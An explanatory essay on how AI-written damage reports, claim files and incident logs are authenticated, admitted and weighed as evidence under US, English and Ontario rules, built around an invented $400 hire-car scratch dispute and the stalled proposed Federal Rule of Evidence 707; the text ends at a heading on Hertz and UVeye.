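# Model-Written Records as Evidence in Disputes Between Two Parties

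## What a model-written record is and what it has to prove

A model-written record is a document about an event, and some or all of the document's wording or findings come from an AI model. Damage reports on hire cars, insurance claim files and incident logs are now often model-written. As with records written by employees, people use them weeks or months later to settle what happened and who should pay.

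Usually one side of the possible dispute, the record holder, runs the system that writes the record and keeps the record afterward. The other party is the one the record holder uses it against, such as a renter or a policyholder. The source material is whatever the model worked from: photographs, audio, sensor data or somebody's notes. People easily confuse the source material with the record because the two often appear on the same page. For example, a photograph of a car door is source material, and the sentence under it, "new scratch on the door", is the record. The photograph may support only part of that sentence.

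### What the model contributes

Models do three jobs in these documents, sometimes all in one sentence. They transcribe or measure, turning speech into text or an image into a length in millimetres. They summarise existing material. They also infer things the source material does not contain, such as whether damage is new, who caused it or what the repair will cost.

Transcription matters most in incident logs, the dated entries that organisations keep about faults, injuries and complaints. The call records at Nationwide, a large US insurer, are similar. In Claims Journal's *Nationwide Spending $100M on AI to Beef up Claims Efficiency, Customer Experience* (2025), Guru Vasudeva, the company's technology chief for property and casualty insurance, describes a tool that fills in part of the call record from the transcript of a customer's call. Suppose a caller says that she noticed water under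 the fridge on Monday, and the entry gives Monday as the date of the leak. Even if the transcript is perfect, the date in the entry is an inference, because she said only when she noticed the water, not when the leak began. The difference could matter if her cover started on the Sunday.

At Nationwide, a claim for a kitchen leak can run for months and collect notes from adjusters, call handlers and several contractors. Vasudeva says staff who took a customer's call used to spend perhaps three or four minutes reading those notes, and now see a model's summary instead. At first, the company had sceptical employees read both and report whether the summary gave them what they needed. That was a sensible test for a tool meant to speed up phone calls, and he names similar measures of success for the call centre: handling time, whether customers got their answer, and how satisfied they were. But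 a summary that works for a phone call may not be enough for a dispute. An adjuster's remark about the floor might be irrelevant to a caller who wants a progress update, but decisive if the customer and the insurer later dispute whether the insurer agreed to replace it.

Among model-written records, damage reports rely most on inference. Hire companies have moved from paper diagrams and manual inspections to digital photographs, AI image analysis and automated scanners, according to Romjue's (2026) trade-press article *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*. *Hertz's AI Damage Scanner Triggers Controversy Over Excessive Customer Charges*, a collection of news stories in the OECD's incident monitor, includes one about a $440 charge for a one-inch scuff. The scuff's length is a measurement, but the claim that the renter owes $440 also depends on conclusions about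 when the scuff appeared, what caused it and how much to charge for it. Insurers use models to reach similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists accident image analysis and estimates of a claim's final settlement value among the uses that insurers reported. In the NAIC's survey of 193 car insurers, published in December 2022, 88% used, planned to use or planned to explore AI or machine learning.

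Transcripts, summaries and inferences need different checks. Anyone with the recording can check a transcript against it. Checking a summary takes longer because the reader has to go through everything the model had to find what was left out. Even all the source material may not be enough to check an inference, so the reader also needs to know how often the method gets such conclusions wrong.

### A disputed scratch

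In this invented example, a hire company photographs a car at pickup and return. A scanner analyses the return images and flags a 40 mm scratch on the left rear door. A language model then writes a damage report, and the company bills the renter $400. The renter denies causing the scratch. The company is the record holder, the renter is the other party, and the two sets of photographs are the source material.

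The damage report is four sentences long, and they do not all rest on the same footing:

| Sentence in the damage report | What the model did | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "40 mm scratch on left rear door." | Measured | The mark is dirt or a reflection, or the length is off |
| "No scratch visible in pickup photographs." | Summarised | A pickup photograph does show the mark |
| "Damage occurred during rental." | Inferred | The scratch was there at pickup, but glare or a poor angle hid it |
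| "Repair cost: $400." | Inferred | A polish would do, or the company never repairs the door |

Most of the dispute is about the step from the second sentence to the third. A scratch can be on the car without showing in a photograph. Whether the step is justified depends on how good the pickup photographs were, which none of the four sentences describes.

### The questions any record faces

Lawyers ask much the same questions about a document whether a clerk or a model wrote it. One is whether the document is relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the outcome more or less probable. This is a low bar, but some records fail it. *Help! Budget says I smoked in my car* (Elliott, 2026) describes a case the consumer advocate took up, in which Budget supported a $450 smoking fee with photographs that didn't show which car they were of.

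Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. In *Draper woman fights to get Turo host booted*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, a renter says that the damaged tyre in the owner's photographs is a different tyre from the one in her own. If she is right, the owner's photographs could be useless as evidence even if they are sharp and unedited.

A record can also raise the problem of hearsay, which is a statement that a person made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts have long been wary of hearsay because nobody can question the person who made the statement. US courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception here is for business records, which admits an organisation's routine records unless they appear untrustworthy. English civil courts admit hearsay by statute, and the parties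 then argue about its value.

Text from a model fits this scheme badly. The US committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules thinks that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output at all. Its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the reason: the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. (The objection survives for any human statement inside the record, such as what the caller said about the fridge.)

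So the next question is whether the method is reliable. The committee compares AI output to an expert witness's opinion, but notes that a fault in AI output may lie deep in a program, where few people could find it. The possible problems it lists include using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend, bias in the underlying data, and a process that people cannot interpret. It has drafted a federal rule on the subject but decided in May 2026 to study it further. Reliability is a particular concern with language models because fluent text gives little warning of error. According to the NAIC briefing, they may produce information that sounds accurate but is incorrect.

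The next question is how much weight the record deserves. In English law, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 provides a useful list of factors under the heading *Safeguards in relation to hearsay evidence*. A court may consider, among other things, whether the statement was made at the time of the events, whether it is an edited account or one made for a particular purpose, whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent matters, and whether the party offering it could reasonably have brought its maker to court as a witness. Parliament wrote the list with human statements in mind, but nearly all of it also applies to the damage report on the scratch.

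### Admitting a record and believing it

Admitting a record only allows the decision-maker to consider it, and they must still decide how much to believe it. In a US jury trial, the judge decides what the jury may see, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. A judge could admit the damage report and the jury could still conclude that the scratch was there all along.

The weight evidence deserves can also differ greatly from first impressions. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheet No.4 Hearsay Evidence* (2014) guides coroners, the officials who investigate deaths in England and Wales. It states that a document of unknown authorship and obscure origin may still carry considerable weight once the coroner considers all the circumstances, while other evidence may be so tinged with false motives that relying on it heavily would be dangerous.

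Even courts confuse the two steps. Furman reports that many US courts had treated the reliability requirements for expert evidence as questions of weight, which led to a rule change in 2023. If reliability is a condition of admission, the company has to show that its scanner works before anyone relies on the result. If reliability only affects weight, the report is admitted regardless, and the renter has to argue that it deserves little weight.

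The usual civil standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. In US federal courts, a judge uses it to decide most of the facts that determine whether evidence is admitted, and the jury uses it to decide the claim. The jury considers all the evidence together, so it weighs the damage report against the renter's own photographs and her account of where she parked. If the evidence shows that the scratch is just as likely to have happened before the rental as during it, a company that has to prove its claim loses.

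The standard is only "more likely than not", so a record can help to meet it without being close to certain. But the company needs to prove several facts, and strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. The scanner could measure the scratch correctly to the millimetre without showing when it appeared.

### Where these disputes end

Hardly anyone takes a dispute over a $400 scratch to a full trial, because a lawyer would cost more than the repair. Most such disputes end at a claims desk, with a card issuer, in a small claims court or before an arbitrator, where the formal rules of evidence apply loosely or not at all.

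Elliott (2026) complains in *Guilty until proven innocent?* that a car hire company decides whether the renter damaged the car and what the repair costs, charges the renter's card, and hears any appeal, with no neutral person involved. He adds that when the bill is below the renter's insurance deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays), no insurance adjuster gets involved to question the claim. He draws on cases that readers bring him, which are better evidence of how the process runs than of how often it goes wrong.

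A renter who can't resolve the charge there can dispute it with the bank that issued the card. Visa describes its cards as a method of payment and generally not a way to collect on or enforce a contract, with conditional exceptions for vehicle rental and some other trades. According to *Visa Car Hire Policies*, a summary by the payment company Teya, a damage charge must be a separate transaction from the rental, and the cardholder must approve it. The summary also presupposes that the damage happened during the rental period, which the renter of the scratched car denies. The merchant answers a dispute with documents, and a section of Visa's *Merchants Dispute Management Guidelines* covers what counts as "compelling evidence".

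Small claims courts have a judge but use an informal procedure. According to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Resolution of Small Claims* (2021), the small claims track is the normal route for most claims up to £10,000 in England and Wales, and people without lawyers who bring modest money claims are by far the largest group of court users. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the strict rules of evidence do not apply on this track, and the judge may limit cross-examination. The ordinary disclosure rules, which require each side to reveal relevant documents to the other, do not apply either. Each side normally sends only the documents it intends to rely on. The hire company would therefore hand over the damage report, but it need not volunteer an earlier draft or the scanner's error history unless the court orders further information.

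Other places have slightly different rules. Ontario's small claims judges may act on any relevant document, even one that no other court would admit, but under Ontario's *Courts of Justice Act* (1990) they may accept a copy only if satisfied that it is authentic. In New York City, the court need not follow the rules of evidence, and under New York State Senate's *Informal and simplified procedure on small claims*, two itemised estimates are enough to prove that a repair is necessary and reasonably priced, unless the other side rebuts that proof. Two estimates could thus establish the $400 but would not show who scratched the door.

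Arbitration is a private hearing before a neutral person, usually provided for in the parties' contract. The American Arbitration Association is the predominant provider in US consumer disputes, according to NCLC's *Using the AAA's Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements*. Under its *2025 Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025), the arbitrator need not follow the legal rules of evidence and decides how much credence to give a written statement. The arbitrator can order a party to produce documents, and can draw adverse inferences if it wilfully refuses. But the renter may never get to question anyone, because the arbitrator now decides cases worth $25,000 or less on documents alone unless he or she thinks a hearing is necessary, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *AAA Unveils Significant Revisions to Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025) explains.

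The lawyers' questions still apply in these places. An English small claims judge has to give reasons, and "the report states it" is a poor reason if nobody knows how the report was produced. These forums admit almost every document, so the parties argue only about how much weight the record deserves, and the other party has fewer ways to find out what is wrong with it. More therefore depends on what the record holder kept and disclosed before any dispute arose.

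### Four properties to examine

How far anyone should rely on a model-written record depends largely on four properties. One is provenance, the documented path from source material to final text, including who or what made each change. With that documentation, the renter could learn whether "damage occurred during rental" came from the scanner, the language model, or a clerk who tidied the draft.

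Stated uncertainty partly replaces cross-examination. A judge can ask a human inspector how sure she is that a scratch is new. In a case decided on documents alone, the record must already state the certainty of each finding separately, because the finding that a scratch is 40 mm long and the finding that it happened during the rental are unlikely to deserve the same confidence.

The record should also make alterations detectable. Anyone with access to the company's files could replace a pickup photograph or reword the report after the renter complains. Even if nobody did, the renter has no reason to trust that, and an honest company benefits as much as she does from being able to prove that the record is unchanged.

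The fourth property is whose interests the system serves, which corresponds to motive on the English list. The company has a stake in the $400, though the model does not. The company also chose the scanner, decided how small a mark is worth reporting, and wrote the instructions the language model used to produce its four sentences.

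## Which rules of evidence apply to the record

No US federal rule of evidence mentions AI, so judges have to apply rules written with people, paper and simpler machines in mind to model-written records. Which rule applies depends on the claim in each sentence and on who or what produced that sentence, so a single record can fall under several rules.

Suppose the $400 dispute over the scratched door came before a federal judge, and the company offered its four-sentence damage report to prove that the renter owes the money. A claim that small would never reach federal court, but state courts use the federal rules as a model, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report, so many state judges would work through much the same steps.

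### Authenticating the report

Rule 901(a) requires the company to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the report is what the company claims it is, even if the judge is not personally convinced. The evidence needed depends on the claim. If the company claims only that its system produced this report for this car on the day of return, an employee who knows the file can testify to that. If the company claims that the report is a correct analysis of the door, it may have to use Rule 901(b)(9), which calls for proof that the "process or system" behind the evidence "produces an accurate result".

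Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) is about authenticity, but it also refers to accuracy, which is oddly out of place there. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy, for example, still produces authentic readings. Courts have nonetheless treated the two as the same, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, collects examples. In a case against an insurer, a federal court in Louisiana considered Google Earth screenshots of the plaintiff's roof. It relied on an earlier appeal ruling that required proof of Google Earth's reliability and accuracy, which is far more than is needed to show that a picture came from Google Earth. A Mississippi court rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they did not address the system's accuracy. Yet a federal appeals court accepted evidence from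 an Apple AirTag, used to trace missing mail, through a witness who did not know how the device worked internally. A hire company therefore can't be sure whether a judge will accept testimony from an employee who knows the file or require a witness who can vouch for the scanner.

The company can also avoid calling a witness at this stage. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies in writing that an electronic process generated the record and that the process produces accurate results. The company must give the renter notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate before trial. (The neighbouring Rule 902(14) does a similar job for copies of electronic data, and a separate draft, Rule 901(c), would deal with suspected AI fakes.)

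A certificate settles only authenticity. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. A thin certificate may not settle even authenticity. In a New York prosecution that the essay describes, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that had allegedly been decrypted and organised using AI. The judge refused to admit them wholesale because the certificate did not show where the information came from or whether it was reliable. Daniel Capra, the reporter who prepares the drafting committee's drafts and memos, thought the judge had arguably confused authenticity with reliability.

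At the hire company, an IT employee could honestly certify that the system stored the damage report and printed it unchanged. But only someone who has seen test results could honestly certify that the scanner can tell a new scratch from an old one.

### Whether a machine's output is hearsay

Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts. A scanner is not a person, so under the rule's plain text its record of a "40 mm scratch" is not hearsay, just as a thermometer reading is not. This matches the committee's view that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output.

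Strangely, the renter loses a set of protections because nobody at the company looked at the car. If a clerk had inspected the door and typed the same four sentences, the company would need a hearsay exception and would have to meet its conditions. The company needs no exception when a model writes them.

In practice, few records are purely mechanical. Suppose a clerk ticked a "no damage" box at pickup and the language model relied on the tick when it wrote the second sentence. The report then contains a human statement, and Rule 805 requires a separate ground for admitting each layer of hearsay. Or suppose the model's draft read "damage may have occurred during rental" and a clerk deleted "may have" before sending it. The finished sentence looks much more like the clerk's own statement. The judge therefore needs to know who wrote what to decide which rule applies, before considering how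 much weight to give the record.

Which side offers the record also matters. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when an opponent uses it against that party. An insurer could therefore use a caller's words about her kitchen leak against her. But the rule covers only her statement that she noticed the water on Monday, not the model's inference about when the leak began.

### The business records exception

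If some of the report is hearsay, the company will turn to Rule 803(6), the business records exception. The rule covers records of opinions and diagnoses as well as events and conditions, so it doesn't exclude a statement merely because it is an inference. The company has to satisfy several conditions, and some are much harder to meet than others when a model wrote the record.

The hardest requirement to meet is that someone with knowledge must have made the record or supplied the information in it. Perhaps nobody looked at the door when the car came back. The engineer who built the scanner knows how it works but has never seen the car, the clerk who filed the report knows only that it exists, and the model is not "someone" in the ordinary sense of the word. The company therefore needs an employee who saw the damage if the judge treats a sentence in the report as hearsay, but it needs no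 hearsay exception if the judge treats the sentence as machine output.

A company can largely avoid the problem by having an attendant look at the door and write down what she sees. She then has knowledge of the scratch, but not of when it happened, unless she also inspected the car at pickup.

The record must also be made at or near the time of the event, as a return scan is. A model can write a new report from stored photographs months later, but the date on the photographs does not make the new text contemporaneous. If the company runs the photographs through a newer version of the model after the renter complains, it has made a different record and should not present it as the original.

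The company must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. Automated systems fit this condition well. A scanner that produces a report on every returned car, for example, makes records routinely. A system that writes a report only after somebody has decided to bill the customer less clearly meets the condition. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a railway's accident report partly because its main use was in litigation.

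The custodian of the records or another qualified witness has to prove all this, in person or by certificate. The witness need not have written the record but should be able to explain how the organisation produces such records. A branch manager can do that for a clerk's report, but may know where a model-written report is filed without knowing what source material the model received or what instructions it followed.

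Even when the company meets these conditions, the judge can exclude the record if the renter shows that the source of the information, or the method or circumstances of the record's preparation, indicates a lack of trustworthiness. To meet this burden, she would want the scanner's error history, which the company or its supplier holds.

Meeting Rule 803(6) removes the hearsay objection but doesn't show that an opinion in the record is sound. If forming that opinion takes expertise, the renter can raise a further objection.

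### Measurement and expert opinion

Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The judge decides these points personally, so the test is much harder to pass than authentication.

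Whether a sentence needs to pass it depends mostly on what a human being would have to know in order to say the same thing in court. The four sentences in the damage report come out differently:

| Sentence in the damage report | If a person said it in court | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "40 mm scratch on left rear door." | Anyone with a ruler could say it | Ordinary evidence |
| "No scratch visible in pickup photographs." | Anyone could look and check | Ordinary evidence, and the jury can look too |
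| "Damage occurred during rental." | Comparing photographs takes no training, but dating a scratch from its edges or rust does | Depends on the reason behind it |
| "Repair cost: $400." | Usually someone who knows the trade | Probably expert opinion |

So the company would have a fairly easy time if the report ended with the measurement. Rule 702 becomes an obstacle when the report also includes a conclusion about when or how the damage happened, based on more than a comparison the jury could make for itself.

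The line is not entirely clear here. The scanner worked out the length from an image, and explaining how it did so takes technical knowledge, even though a layperson could have found the length with a ruler. A judge could reasonably ask for some proof that the scanner measures properly, but that is much less to ask for than proof that it can date damage.

At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, and Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, drew a similar distinction for Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. Both separated copying a phone from using software to analyse the contents, for example to work out who the owner's key contacts are. The *Texas Law Review* essay quotes a related point from the New York City Bar Association, that ordinary computer software can produce both inferential and non-inferential output. A damage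 report can contain both kinds in four sentences, or even in one. If the system writes "new 40 mm scratch", the judge has to consider "40 mm" and "new" separately before deciding what to let in, because they need different support.

### The lay-witness gap

Rule 702 clearly applies if the company calls an engineer who used the scanner to form an opinion, but less clearly if it sends the clerk from the hire desk with a printout. Furman describes the same problem with facial recognition, where the only witness may be someone who "pressed the button" without understanding the software. A Rule 902(13) certificate raises a similar problem because it lets the company authenticate the printout without calling a witness.

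Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

This gives the company a perverse incentive to call the clerk rather than the engineer. If the engineer testifies, the renter can demand proof that the scanner's method is reliable and can question someone who understands it, but the renter may be able to do neither if the clerk testifies instead.

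Existing rules may narrow this gap. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that rest on specialised knowledge, and a judge could treat the clerk's evidence as an attempt to get around that. The Justice Department points to Rule 611, which gives judges control over how parties present evidence. But the clerk can reply that she is only reporting what the screen showed, not giving her own opinion. Judges can find a way to exclude the printout if they want to, but they can also admit it without any inquiry into reliability.

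### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new rule, Rule 707. On June 10, 2025, the committee's parent body voted to publish a draft for comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The draft, published that August, applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. It required such evidence to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, but exempted "simple scientific instruments".

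By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many objected to its breadth. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that "machine-generated" covered the output of everything from household appliances to mobile phones, most of which courts readily accept through ordinary witnesses. An injured driver, for example, might have had to pay for an expert to use location data from her own phone, or at least argue about whether a phone is a simple scientific instrument.

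Others thought the draft would backfire. In *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, praised the goal of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argued that the text would let in more of it. A common worry was that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to call one. Roth disagreed, writing in her comment letter that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right on the committee's own reading of Rule 702, although a rule that explicitly covers the practice could still make it more common.

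There was also a dispute about whether to borrow the test for human experts at all. Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January 15 hearing argued that judges should not have to adapt the vocabulary of human expertise to models and algorithms, and that the committee should write standards for machine opinions directly. The committee saw a practical problem with this, because the same scanner would then face one set of requirements if an engineer testified about it and another if nobody did.

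#### The May 2026 redraft

In May 2026 the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable. The strictest also required an expert at trial, so that there would be someone to cross-examine. The members preferred a middle version, which would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

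The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and writes out the Rule 702 requirements in full. It drops the exemption for simple instruments but exempts facts that are beyond reasonable dispute, such as distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept without proof. It also makes notice a condition, so the company would have to warn the renter early enough for her to respond.

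The accompanying draft note is the most useful part for anyone with a model-written record, because it lists what a judge would usually look at. Applied to the scanner, the list goes roughly as follows:

- Was the training data representative? If the scanner learned mostly from white cars in bright light, that tells a judge little about its accuracy on a black car in a dim garage.
- Has anyone validated the system in conditions close enough to these? A test on dents says little about scratches.
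- What does the system keep, what does it delete, and can anyone reproduce or audit the result?
- Has anyone independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the renter and independent evaluators get access to it?
- Has the renter received enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what she would get about a human expert?

The note advises that if nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusion, the judge should usually find that the company has not shown the method to be reliable. The company could still succeed by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and prove through validation studies that it rarely makes mistakes. Because the other side may find it hard to challenge AI output at trial, the note also suggests that judges tell juries not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

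The draft's scope is unclear in some cases. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The scanner easily fits this definition. A language model that only condenses an adjuster's notes fits less obviously, although a lawyer could point out that it works by predicting text. The draft also doesn't specify how much a clerk has to rewrite before a sentence stops being a product of AI.

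#### What happened next

The changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, and the committee chose not to start one. It agreed unanimously to take the middle version to a conference of technologists and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting. That meeting was scheduled for October 15, 2026, in Boston, according to the official notice reposted by the procurement site Govly (2026). The conference was meant to examine whether the drafts were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

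The project has since lost momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, online by early November, reports that the effort is bogged down by concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. The *Texas Law Review* essay had already put the rule's earliest possible effective date at December 2029. Federal judges will therefore have to apply the existing rules to model-written records for at least the next few years.

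### Is a new rule necessary?

The main factual disagreement is whether parties are already offering AI conclusions without experts. The Justice Department told the committee that this problem had yet to materialise in court and that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. It also worried about established technologies that now contain some AI. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem exists today, particularly in criminal cases. Owens, the federal defender, agreed, saying that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence.

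Federal prosecutors, who offer a lot of machine evidence, and defenders, who have to contest it, both have a stake in the answer. Nobody has produced a good count. Published court opinions would not supply one for disputes like the one over the scratch, which rarely lead to an opinion.

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial, once a judge has admitted it, without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine. The middle version of the redraft leaves that problem open, because the expert might appear only before the judge or, as Roth read the text, only on paper. The jury would then see the output with nobody to answer questions about it.

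The obvious objection to requiring an expert every time is the cost, since no company will hire one over $400. But under a strict rule, the company could still win some of these cases with the photographs, testimony from an attendant who looked at the door, and an ordinary repair quote. The renter can examine all of these herself, and she would be better off arguing about them than about the output of a scanner she knows nothing about. The rule would make it harder for the company to win when the AI output is the only evidence, but those are also the cases where an unreliable system could do the most harm.

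On balance, the case for some rule seems stronger than the case for waiting. Opponents have shown that the problem is hard to define and perhaps still uncommon, but they have not explained why a party should be able to avoid questions about reliability by choosing a witness who knows less.

### Academic alternatives

Academics have proposed other ways to deal with the gap, the oldest of them in Roth's 2017 article "Machine Testimony". Roth argued that some machines are sources whose credibility matters, much as a witness's does. A machine can mislead because somebody designed it to, because it expresses its results unclearly or because its analysis is faulty. She thought the hearsay rule suited machines poorly, since putting a machine under oath achieves nothing, and proposed other safeguards: rules for design and operation, disclosure and access before trial, tests of reliability, and ways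 to impeach a machine with its past errors or inconsistent results.

This is probably the best diagnosis for the damage report. The renter's problem is that she can't inspect the scanner, and access to it would help her more than cross-examining the clerk. The May 2026 draft note similarly addresses audits, independent evaluation and access for the other side. But access is useful to someone with the time and skill to run tests, and a renter with a $400 bill will usually have neither, though a consumer group or a regulator might have both.

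Bellin proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. He observes that evidence law already has a way to handle complicated sources that are not in the courtroom. When the source is a person, a witness generally can't repeat what the source said, because it is hearsay. In his abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he stresses that his proposal would not exclude every AI statement, and that the existing framework is surprisingly good at separating the statements courts should admit from those they should not.

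The proposal is attractive because it closes the gap directly, since the clerk could not simply repeat what the screen showed. It also reverses the committee's reasoning. If courts exclude hearsay because nobody can question the source, the impossibility of cross-examining a model could equally be a reason to apply the hearsay rule.

The hearsay exceptions complicate Bellin's idea, above all the one for business records. If AI statements were hearsay, it would be unclear whether a model could count as the "someone with knowledge" that Rule 803(6) requires. If it could, the company's routine damage reports would be admitted unless the renter in each case showed that they were untrustworthy, whereas the Rule 707 draft would require the company to prove that they were reliable. If a model could not count, many useful logs would be excluded unless a human had seen the same events. The merits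 of Bellin's idea for commercial records therefore depend on how courts or rule-makers would adapt that exception. The idea works better for the officer who consulted ChatGPT, because that conversation was not a routine record.

#### Abolishing Rule 901(b)(9)

Edward Imwinkelried, another evidence scholar, wants to repeal the rule on processes and systems. He argues that the other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate a particular item, while this one concerns whether a system works. In his view, the judge should decide that question under the higher standard, and leaving the rule among the authentication rules encourages courts to apply the lower one. The committee's reporter agreed that the rule is problematic but warned that repealing it could cause trouble for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

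*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* tests that warning by searching two legal databases for federal opinions on the rule issued between January 2020 and April 1, 2026. It found 19. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two of them. In thirteen, someone mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the item. Almost all of the opinions involved computers, phones, tracking devices and similar technology, and none involved scales or blood pressure machines.

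This suggests that repeal would cause little disruption, though the evidence is thin. As the essay notes, disputes over uncontroversial scales don't reach a written opinion, so the absence of scales from the sample does not show that courts never apply the rule to them. Only one of the 19 cases involved AI.

The essay also gives a reason for keeping Rule 901(b)(9) that the reporter had not emphasised. Now that the Rule 707 draft covers only AI, Rule 901(b)(9) would be the only check on the reliability of other complex software when a layperson offers its output, even though the check is in the wrong place. The essay concludes that the rule should perhaps stay for now, which seems right, especially for hire companies' systems. A damage report may combine an AI scanner with ordinary software that matches photographs to bookings, and if that software made a matching error, the wrong renter would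 be billed for the scratch.

The committee's draft note would have dealt with the overlap more simply. Evidence that met Rule 702 or 707 would also satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but meeting Rule 901(b)(9) alone would not be enough.

### England and Ontario

Ontario may get specific rules sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text is expected in November 2026.

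The hearsay debate matters less in English civil courts, because they admit hearsay anyway. They also start by presuming that a computer was working properly. Recent reform work there has concentrated on documents that people prepare for the case itself. In 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on the use of AI in court documents. It proposed that trial witness statements include a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by rephrasing or strengthening what the witness said. Experts would have to identify and explain any use of AI in their reports beyond administrative tasks.

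The proposals would not apply directly to the damage report, because the company wrote it before there was a case and it is neither a witness statement nor an expert's report. They would matter if the branch manager made a witness statement for trial. She could attach the damage report and say where it came from, but if she had a model turn it into her own account of how the door was scratched, she could not honestly make the declaration.

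## Whose interests the system is set up to serve

A record can meet every rule of evidence, contain no false statements and still favour the company that produced it. The hire company made several decisions about its system long before the renter collected the car, and those decisions shaped all four sentences of the damage report about the scratch.

One decision was to have the scanner search the return photographs for scratches, while the language model only looks over the pickup photographs to write its second sentence. So if glare hid an old scratch at pickup, the scratch appears to be new at return, even though "no scratch visible in pickup photographs" is true.

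The company also decided what to leave out. Perhaps an attendant walked round the car at return and noticed nothing, or the pickup photograph of the left rear door is blurred. Leaving these facts out doesn't make any sentence in the report false, but anyone who knew them would be less confident in the charge.

Default wording can have a similar effect. A template might print "no earlier damage on file" for a car that nobody had inspected, which would be accurate but misleading. "First seen at return" and "occurred during rental" could describe the same pair of photographs, but only the second suggests that the renter owes $400. The price list can also inflate a bill, for example by setting the charge for every scratch at the cost of repainting the door.

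The company also had to decide how sure it should be before sending a bill. That choice probably matters most, and simple arithmetic shows how much it depends on whose losses the company counts.

### The threshold for a charge

Let *p* be the probability that the scratch happened during the rental. Let C1 be the cost of a wrong charge, meaning a bill to a renter who did not cause the damage, and let C2 be the cost of a missed charge, meaning no bill to a renter who did. If the company sends the bill, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × C1. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Billing is the cheaper choice when

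(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a missed charge loses the company $400, while a wrong one costs it $20 in staff time handling the complaint. The threshold is then 20/420, or about 5%, so a company that considers only its own costs should bill the renter even if it is 90% sure she did not cause the scratch.

| What the company counts as the cost of a wrong charge | C1 | Threshold |
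|---|---|---|
| Handling the complaint | $20 | 5% |
| Handling the complaint, plus $200 of lost future business | $220 | 35% |
| The renter's loss | $400 | 50% |

The 50% threshold matches the preponderance of the evidence, the civil standard of proof, because under that standard, mistakes against either side count as equally bad.

A hire company could reasonably object that $20 is too low, because customers who feel cheated rent elsewhere and tell their friends. But some renters pay a wrong bill because arguing would take too long, and the company then gains $400. If more than about one in 21 wrongly billed renters pays without disputing the bill, wrong charges bring in more money than they cost. The company would then profit, on average, from billing a renter however unlikely the charge is to be correct.

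Nothing in the damage report shows which threshold the company chose. "Damage occurred during rental" reads the same whether the system put the probability at 6% or 99%. (The threshold alone doesn't determine how many bills are wrong, which also depends on the system's error rates and on how often cars come back with new damage.)

### Hertz and UVeye

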